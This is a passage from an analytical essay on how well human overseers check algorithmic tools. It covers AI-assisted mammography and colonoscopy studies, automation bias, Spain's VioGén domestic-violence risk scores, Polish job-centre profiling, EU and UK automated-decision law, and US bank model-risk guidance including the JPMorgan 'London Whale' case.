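Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial's strengths included its size and real-world setting. He also pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and collected no data on race or ethnicity. Only 16 radiologists took part. They had moderate to high experience, and all but two had read screening scans for more than five years.

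### PRAIM and the radiologist's choice

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was larger, covering 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every scan whether or not they used AI, so the study tested the software as an addition to double reading, not a replacement for a reader. The software labelled scans that looked normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting her to look again.

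Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women with AI support, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the software, rather than having scans assigned at random. A radiologist who turned it on when she had time to concentrate and left it off when she was rushing through a backlog would find more cancers with it on, even if it did nothing. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and for how suspicious the software considered it, but they couldn't adjust for things they hadn't recorded, such as tiredness. The large number of women narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

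PRAIM is most useful alongside MASAI. It used different software in Germany, under ordinary working conditions, and detection rose there too. MASAI's result is therefore less likely to have depended on something peculiar to Transpara or to 16 Swedish radiologists. PRAIM provides little evidence on whether a clinic can safely drop the second reader, since the German clinics never did.

### What happens when the software is wrong

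A radiologist working with software can do well on average and still do badly on the scans that the software gets wrong. Dratsch and co-authors looked at those scans separately in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also discusses. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

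| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's advice was correct, the three groups performed almost equally. A hospital that tested its radiologists on ordinary cases, where the software is nearly always right, might conclude that a beginner supervises it as well as a veteran. When the advice was wrong, the veterans were more than twice as likely as the beginners to choose the right rating, but even they got more than half of those scans wrong.

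The danger in a clinic is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a lot. A rating can also be off by one step on the scale without changing what happens to the patient. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans with no advice.

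A smaller experiment did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI and once without. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear rating 19 times out of 30 without its help, but only seven times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

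Experience helped in both experiments, but only the aneurysm study suggests that it might be enough, and its very experienced group supplied just 30 ratings. A clinic that copied MASAI with trainees as readers, or showed the marks from the start, would use the same software but couldn't rely on the trial's results.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

Trials are expensive, so hospitals and regulators often look for data that is easier to collect, such as how often doctors disagree with the software. One widely quoted example concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* says that radiologists overrode an FDA-cleared tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right in nearly nine in ten of those cases. It treats this as evidence of the value of human judgment.

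The figures come from research that Goldberg-Stein presented at a conference before the final version appeared. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports 708 disagreements in 32,501 scans. Calling them overrides assumes that the radiologist saw the software's answer and rejected it, but she could have reached a different answer without seeing it. Chest specialists then reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, according to DOTmed. In the conference version the figure was only 77%, so the "nine times in ten" may depend a good deal on how the experts settled the disputes.

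The override rate was only 2% because most of the scans showed no clot, and the software and the radiologist easily agreed on those. In 15% of patients with a confirmed clot, the radiologist found a clot that the software had missed. So oversight can be very useful despite a low override rate when the errors are rare and serious.

It can also go with poor oversight. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 10,000 scans.

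| | Good software, attentive radiologists | Worse software, inattentive radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 200 | 900 |
| Errors the radiologists correct | 180 | 180 |
| Correct outputs they spoil | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Errors left | 40 | 740 |

Both hospitals could report that their radiologists overrode the software in 2% of cases and were right nine times in ten, even though the catch rate is 90% in one and 20% in the other. As in Utah, the specialists in the real study reviewed only the disagreements, which would look the same in both hospitals.

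A change in the override rate over time is just as hard to interpret. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software for the same condition. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's reports of a clot at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it as carefully. By then each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month, which makes the second explanation more worrying, although the time they spent on a diagnosis stayed about the same.

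Patients were no more likely to die, which is some evidence against large harms but can't rule out smaller ones, because most patients have no clot and many of those who do would survive a delay. A hospital could learn more by having experts reread the scans behind a few hundred accepted results without seeing the software's answer. It could also compare radiologists' rejection rates. Zentefis found that these varied widely, and if the radiologists were reading similar scans, some were probably rejecting too many results or too few.

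### Whether doctors keep the skill to disagree

Even a good trial measures radiologists' performance only while it runs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues, as Crootof and colleagues do, that overseers lose skills they no longer practise. If that is right, a hospital could adopt an arrangement that passed its trial and find some years later that its radiologists miss things they used to catch.

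The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI at the end of 2021 to find adenomas. It compared the examinations they still did without AI with examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced.

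Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate this from anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier. Including the 734 examinations that used AI, the doctors did 1,382 in the later three months, up from 795, and doctors find less when they hurry. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

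The study's figures for examinations that did use AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Randomised trials have generally found that such software helps, and *Augmentation or erosion* counts colonoscopy among the uses with the strongest evidence of benefit. If the software also helped in Poland, something else probably lowered detection in the later period. Loss of skill could be part of the cause, but so could harder working conditions or different patients. A study that also followed centres without AI over the same months would help separate these causes.

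In MASAI, the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether they would read scans from the AI group or the control group, so each of them spent about half of their sessions reading without AI, which may have kept them in practice. A clinic that used AI support for every scan would lose those sessions. It would also have 44% fewer readings to share out, so it would need fewer radiologists or give each of them less practice. The clinic could give up some of the time saved to keep some sessions without AI, and use them to check whether its radiologists still find as many cancers on their own.

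## Government risk scores and the official who must decide

Errors are harder to count in police scores for the risk of domestic violence than in radiology. A tumour that a radiologist misses keeps growing, so researchers can count it later, but a high risk score leads to protection that may prevent the predicted attack. Public authorities also have duties to the people they make decisions about, who may have a right to reasons, a hearing and someone to hold responsible.

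### How VioGén scores a case

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. Between 2007 and January 2025, they used it for more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million assessments, according to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current procedure.

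Suppose a woman reports that her former husband has threatened to kill her. An officer tries to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, documents and the man's statement, and then fills in a form. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version introduced in 2019, which had 35 indicators. VioGén's indicators have included death threats, the use of weapons, extreme jealousy and the woman's intention to leave.

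The program gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those present and compares the total with fixed thresholds. In an earlier version, a total above 21.9 meant medium risk and one above 34.7 meant high risk. A woman with a total of 20 would have been rated low risk, but one more indicator worth two points would have moved her to medium. The program doesn't learn from new cases. It is much simpler than most of the AI systems described so far, but the officer using it is in a similar position to a doctor who has a program's recommendation on her screen.

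| Risk level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Next assessment due, under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 45.3% | Level abolished |
| Low | 41.8% | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Each level comes with compulsory protection measures. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) says that officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels, and at the highest may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The ministry abolished the "not appreciated" level in 2025, noting that some women rated as being at no particular risk were later attacked, a few of them seriously. The overhaul followed questions about whether the system worked, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after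 criticism* (2025).

### Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it

According to the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the program. In practice, she can raise the risk level if she knows something the form doesn't capture, but she can't lower it.

This rule limits the harm a bad override can do to the woman. Wrongly raising the risk level wastes police time, but wrongly lowering it could leave her unprotected. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a score that judges use to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, because a wrongly raised score can put an innocent person in jail.

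Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not appreciated" without investigating further. In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

Officers seldom use their power to change the program's result. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both report a 2014 study that found officers kept the result in 95% of cases. Raising a case from medium to high risk creates more work, because the officer has to reassess it every week instead of every month and her unit has to provide more protection. Eticas adds that officers reportedly relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload.

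In Madrid in 2022, the police accepted the program's low risk score for Lobna Hemid, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The case shows how much can depend on an officer's decision to accept a low score, though a more cautious officer might also have had no grounds for raising it. One death can't show that the program is inaccurate, since a low risk isn't zero.

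Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight, but the figure can't support that alone. It is old, and as with the radiologists' 2% override rate, few changes could mean that the program is usually right or that nobody is checking. The figure also leaves out the officer's influence on the inputs. An officer who believes that a woman is in danger may judge her husband's jealousy "extreme" and tick the box, which raises the score without an override.

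That influence can also work against the woman. An officer who doesn't believe her may enter answers that understate the risk, get a low score and see no reason to raise it. One woman told Eticas that an officer had called her a liar. She waited at the station for 12 hours, until the next shift, to report the violence to somebody else. A rule against lowering her score doesn't stop an officer from filling in the form badly.

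### What the audits could and couldn't find

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2017 study by VioGén's developers measured an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman whose abuser attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman whose abuser didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, considers VioGén among the best available.

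Predicting murder is much harder. Since 2019, VioGén has also used a separate scale to look for cases in which the man may kill. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%. In the first half of 2021, Spain recorded 70,723 police reports of partner violence and 21 killings, so suppose that 30 out of 100,000 reported cases end in a killing. At the developers' rates, the scale would flag 25 of the 30, along with about 40,000 others. Only about one flagged case in 1,600 would end in a killing, and the true share is probably smaller, because most murdered women had never gone to the police. The flag prompts the judge to consider a further expert assessment. Still, an officer who assumes that any given flag is a false alarm will nearly always be right, which makes it easy to stop taking the flags seriously.

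Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit, but the audit never took place, so Eticas tried to check the system from outside. Without access to VioGén's data, it used court records of 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. It found that 71 had received no protection order and called these cases false negatives. But judges decide on protection orders, so, as Eticas acknowledges, the figure describes the whole system, not the algorithm's miss rate.

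Eticas also claims that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to murdered women without children. Of the murdered women with children, 48% had received protection, compared with 29% of those without. Only 21 of the women had no children, so the 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure runs from about 11% to 52%. The records also show which women received protection, but not their scores. The difference in protection rates is a good reason for an audit with proper access, but it doesn't show that the program is biased.

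The developers set the thresholds partly so that the number of women at each risk level would fit the resources available for protection. The thresholds are fixed, so a budget cut wouldn't automatically change anyone's score, and Eticas goes too far in inferring that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow. But "medium risk" still partly reflects how many police officers Spain had when the thresholds were set. An officer who thinks of the levels as a purely scientific measure of danger may be too reluctant to raise one.

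The audit's interviews are more useful for understanding how the form works in practice. Eticas interviewed 31 women it found through a survivors' network, so they may not be typical. More than 80% described problems with the form. Many had answered it soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. If a woman was too shaken to remember a threat from the month before, an accuracy test on completed forms wouldn't reveal it.

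Even an auditor with full access would struggle to measure whether officers improve the scores. If nothing happens after an officer raises a woman's risk level and the police guard her house, the increase may have been unnecessary or may have saved her life. A randomized comparison would leave some women at the lower level, which no police force could ethically do. An auditor could instead give officers old or invented case files, some with scores deliberately set too low, and count how many of those scores they raise.

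### Poland's unemployed and the clerks who agreed

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to score unemployed people. Staff entered each person's details and interview answers, and the program assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, could get very little. The government presented the program as a tool to help clerks, who could change a profile if they thought it was wrong.

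Clerks changed the result in 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), and later accounts give three explanations. Clerks lacked the time to consider each case, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed the result, and believed that the computer was objective.

Training might have dealt with the last of these, but not with the other two. A clerk who was sure a profile was wrong would still have had a queue outside her door. She might also have had to explain a change to her manager, but she probably wouldn't have had to explain to anyone why she accepted the profile. The clerks also entered the answers, so, like the Spanish officers, some may have influenced the profile without overriding it.

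Poland abolished the profiling system in 2019 for a reason unrelated to its override rate. The Constitutional Tribunal had found in 2018 that the government set out in a regulation which personal data the profiling would use, when the constitution required a statute.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Police use of systems such as VioGén falls under a separate EU directive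 with a similar rule.

The word "solely" could let organisations avoid the rule by having someone approve every result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token approval isn't enough. The Polish clerks formally had the authority. It is harder to prove whether a clerk who changes almost nothing is considering the data, because the records look the same whether the clerk checked carefully and agreed or didn't look at all.

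In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, or from the lender, which didn't.

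A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision, depending on how much the score determines what that person does. The court didn't define "strongly", and an acceptance rate can't settle the question, just as the override rate couldn't in radiology. A better test would be whether evidence against the score made any difference to the official's decision in cases where the official had such evidence. The judgment doesn't ban scoring, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply.

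Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

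The Act also allows more automated decisions. A significant automated decision no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations must instead tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. If a rushed clerk's involvement counted as "meaningful", the people whose cases she approves would lose these rights. An authority has an incentive to describe her role generously, and nothing in the Act requires it to measure how many wrong scores she corrects.

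### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green thinks better definitions won't solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

Green begins with an assumption these policies share, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him calling this "an uninterrogated assumption". He then reviews research on how people use algorithmic advice and finds that they often defer to it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. If so, requiring human oversight gives little protection against a bad algorithm.

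Requiring an official to make the decision can also do harm. An agency might struggle to defend a flawed risk score if the score made the decision, but it can defend the same score much more easily by saying that a trained official always has the last word. Green writes that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". When something goes wrong, the official who accepted the score gets the blame, rather than the people who bought it and set her workload. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for the related habit of calling a system "human in the loop" to make it sound safe.

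Green would still let agencies rely on human oversight, but only if they first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then show with evidence that the oversight they propose works. He wants the public to be able to review both justifications, and agencies to get democratic approval before they use the system. This would move the burden of proof from critics to agencies. In the Polish case, the ministry would have had to show beforehand that clerks with that much time and those supervisors could spot a wrong profile, whereas at present a critic has to show that the clerks weren't really checking.

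The claim about blame is weaker in Spain, where the National Court held the ministry liable and not just the officers. An agency could also learn to write convincing justifications, as firms do under other risk-management rules, so his proposal depends on someone being able to reject a bad one. If the police must decide the same night whether to guard a woman's house, rejecting VioGén leaves them with an officer's unaided judgment. The agency's evidence should therefore compare an officer using the score with whatever would replace that arrangement.

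### The experiments on pretrial risk scores

Some of the evidence behind Green's argument comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited about 550 people online and showed each one short profiles of 25 real defendants. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw predictions from a risk model Green and Chen had built. Courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

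People who saw the model's predictions still did worse than the model alone, because they added more errors by departing from it than they corrected. They also couldn't judge how accurate the model's predictions or their own had been. This is a serious problem for oversight, since an official who can't tell a good prediction from a bad one doesn't know when to override the model. The model's predictions also raised people's risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. A fairness test of the model alone would have missed this, because part of the bias came from how people used the model.

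*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment that tested decisions as well as predictions. Its 2,140 participants decided about either pretrial release or government loans. A judge deciding on release has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty. Seeing a risk score made participants react more strongly to increases in risk, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. So a score can make someone's predictions more accurate and still change how much weight they give a defendant's liberty, even if nobody decided that it should.

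None of the participants in these experiments were judges. They read a few lines about each defendant, heard no lawyers and knew that nobody would go to jail. A judge with years of practice may do better, or may be more worried about releasing somebody who then commits a murder. The experiments also gave participants almost no information that the model lacked, which would make it hard for any overseer to improve on its score. The experiments are therefore good evidence against assuming that an official will improve on a score, but weak evidence about how a particular court would perform.

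### Why an official may still have to decide

One reply to Green is that the state owes people a fair procedure, whether or not officials make fewer errors. A risk score describes what happened on average to people with similar answers. A person who loses their liberty or a benefit can reasonably ask why it should happen to them, and "people like you often reoffend" is a poor answer. They may have facts that nobody thought to put on the form, and someone must be able to hear those facts, respond to them and take responsibility for the result. On this view, a more accurate score doesn't make up for the lack of a fair procedure.

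The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending using a secret method. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but held that a score can't determine the sentence and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also noted that Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score.

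Checking the answers has limited value. VioGén's report to the judge lists every indicator as present, absent or unknown. A woman who sees that the officer marked "death threats" as absent, and has messages that prove otherwise, can have the mistake corrected. But one of the developers declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula, so she can't work out beforehand whether the correction would move her from low to medium. She also has to know that there is a score, and 35% of the women Eticas interviewed said that nobody had told them theirs. The 2025 protocol now requires police to tell each woman her level and the most important indicators behind it, and to keep proof that they did.

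The Court of Justice added to this right in February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

An official who accepts every score can still give reasons by looking through the file afterwards for facts that fit, and her written decision may read exactly like one she had thought about. The argument for a fair procedure only works if the person being scored can change the outcome by what they say. An auditor could check this, for example by measuring how often decisions change after hearings at which someone produced new evidence. If they almost never change, the hearings are probably of little use to anyone. If an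 official's own hunches turn out to add errors, an authority could let her change a score only for reasons that she records and the person can challenge.

### Laux's proposal to plan for unreliable overseers

Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence that overseers are unreliable but wants to keep them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he compares them with politicians and judges. Democracies hold elections, split up powers and allow appeals because some people in power will be incompetent or dishonest. Laux argues that whoever writes the rules on AI oversight should likewise expect overseers to lack competence or have bad incentives. He also thinks the EU AI Act gives too little guidance on making oversight effective.

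He proposes six principles: justification, mandates that expire, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. In VioGén, justification could mean that an officer has to record why she left a score unchanged as well as why she raised it. Accepting a score would then require an explanation, which it seems not to have required in Poland. An expiring mandate could mean that officers requalify every few years on test cases that include some wrong scores.

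Collective decisions take the most staff time of these. Having two officers assess every woman would double the work, and the second may copy the first one's answers if she can see them. Reassessing only a sample would take far less time. Spanish police have made about 400,000 assessments a year on average. Redoing 1% of them would mean 4,000 a year, which at an hour each would take a little over two full-time officers. The second officer would work from the woman's original statement, without seeing the first form or score. The police could then see which stations tend to mark threats as absent when the second officer finds them in the statement, and could call those women back.

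## Bank models: supervising how an organisation uses a model

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have asked banks to have independent experts question their models. The supervisors treat even an accurate model as a possible source of risk, because a bank can use it for the wrong job or rely on it too heavily. Their guidance therefore covers how a bank builds, checks and uses a model, and who inside the bank has the power to object to it.

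### Why an accurate model can be risky

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, wrote the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7. It traces model risk mainly to errors in a model and incorrect use of it.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which customers won't repay a personal loan, and it correctly predicts that 2% will default. The bank then uses the same model to approve 1,000 business loans of $300,000 each. It expects 20 defaults (2%), but 60 borrowers (6%) default. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, it loses $9 million instead of the expected $3 million, even though the model is still as accurate for personal loans as before.

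A bank can also misuse a model unintentionally. If it built the model during years of low unemployment and unemployment then doubles, the bank is using the model in untested conditions.

The main safeguard in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", in which informed and objective people look for a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who understands a model may still achieve nothing if the head of trading can ignore her, or may keep quiet if her bonus depends on the trading desk. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention their incentives.

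The people who use a model every day can also challenge it, and they often know the business better than the reviewers do. But the supervisors warned that users are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". For example, a trader will probably complain if a model overstates his risk, but not if it understates it.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle that a sound model with accurate outputs "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused".

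The agencies also explained in more detail how a bank should judge the size of the risk. A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Its materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business relies on its output, and on its purpose. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. The overall model risk is the inherent risk considered in light of materiality, though there is no formula for combining the two.

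If the bank in the example uses its model for $50 million of loans, it may decide that the model is immaterial and do little more than list it and watch its performance. If it uses the same model for $20 billion of loans, it should test the model much harder, even if the error rate is the same. It should also consider its models together, since ten models that all assume rising house prices could fail at once.

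| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, with simpler practices for small banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing in the organisation |
| Review of models | Expected every year | Timing depends on the model |
| Board of directors | Explicit duties | No explicit duties |

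*Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, lists the yearly review and the board's duties among the things the agencies removed. The agencies also dropped the warning about users who don't question results that suit them. The guidance now mentions incentives only in a passage on conflicts of interest, such as those between a model's developers and its validators.

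### Validating a model without a theory

Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. It usually happens before the bank first uses the model and has three parts.

The first is conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. This is easier to judge when the model is based on a theory. For example, a mortgage model might assume that people stop paying when they lose their jobs and owe more than their house is worth, and a validator can check whether that is still true. A machine-learning model trained to find patterns in 200 inputs has no such theory to check. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in such cases.

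Interpretability measures estimate how each input affects the output. A validator might discover that the model rates people who apply at three in the morning as much riskier, and ask whether this pattern will last or is an accident of the data. For benchmarking, she could run the bank's older, simpler model on the same 10,000 applicants. If the two models' results differ for 600 of them, she can examine those first. But if both models were trained on data from the same years of low unemployment, they could be making the same mistakes about the other 9,400, so, as in Utah, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

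The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. For loans this can take years, and it leaves out the applicants the bank refused. The third part, monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. If customers or markets change, the bank may need to rebuild the model or adjust its output, for example by adding a percentage point to every predicted default rate during a recession.

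The agencies let a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as restricting the model's use. The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

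In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London held them for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. One trader's positions were so large that people in the market called him the "London Whale". The bank published an internal task force's report on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March.

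The bank controlled the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95% level the bank used, losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model. Its measured risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders had not cut their holdings to match. Over the first quarter, they tripled the face value of the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion.

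The new model contained a spreadsheet mistake. To measure how much certain rates had moved, its developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum:

Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet would give 2.0% instead of the correct 3.9%. The task force concluded that the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, though it couldn't say by how much.

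The developer of JPMorgan's new VaR model had never built one before and was under pressure to finish quickly. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. A separate review group at the bank recognised that this invited errors, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. The group also required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual losses.

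A longer back-test would probably have exposed a VaR that was half what it should have been. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR about 12 or 13 times. If daily gains and losses follow a normal bell curve, losses would exceed half that VaR about 51 times. Over only 20 days, losses would exceed the halved VaR about four times on average, compared with once for the correct one. About one 20-day back-test in five would show two or fewer such losses, which wouldn't look suspicious.

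Other warnings didn't stop the traders either. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk official in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". That model measured something different from VaR, and its closeness to the final loss may be luck. Still, staff did little testing before accepting the model that halved their reported risk, and they rejected the one with the alarming result. Less than a year earlier, SR 11-7 had warned that users might do this.

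The subcommittee also blamed the OCC, which had received reports of the breaches but failed to investigate them. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The VaR model was wrong, so this case doesn't show an accurate model being misused. A correct model would have shown the danger sooner, but it might not have prevented the losses, since the office was already ignoring other limits. The case also partly supports the agencies' view that structure isn't enough, because JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from its traders and approved the model anyway.

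### Guidance that supervisors can't enforce

SR 26-2 would apply to a bank of JPMorgan's size. A bank with $30 billion in assets or less may still find it relevant if it uses many complex models or does business that is unusual for a small bank.

But no bank has to follow it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it told banks to make their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices, and the penalties can be large. American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in 2013, after the bank had already lost the money.

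The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other machine-learning models. Suppose a loan officer sees a default score from a machine-learning model and a summary of the applicant's finances from a chatbot. SR 26-2 covers the score but not the summary, even if the summary persuades her to refuse the loan. The bank's own risk management is supposed to cover the summary.

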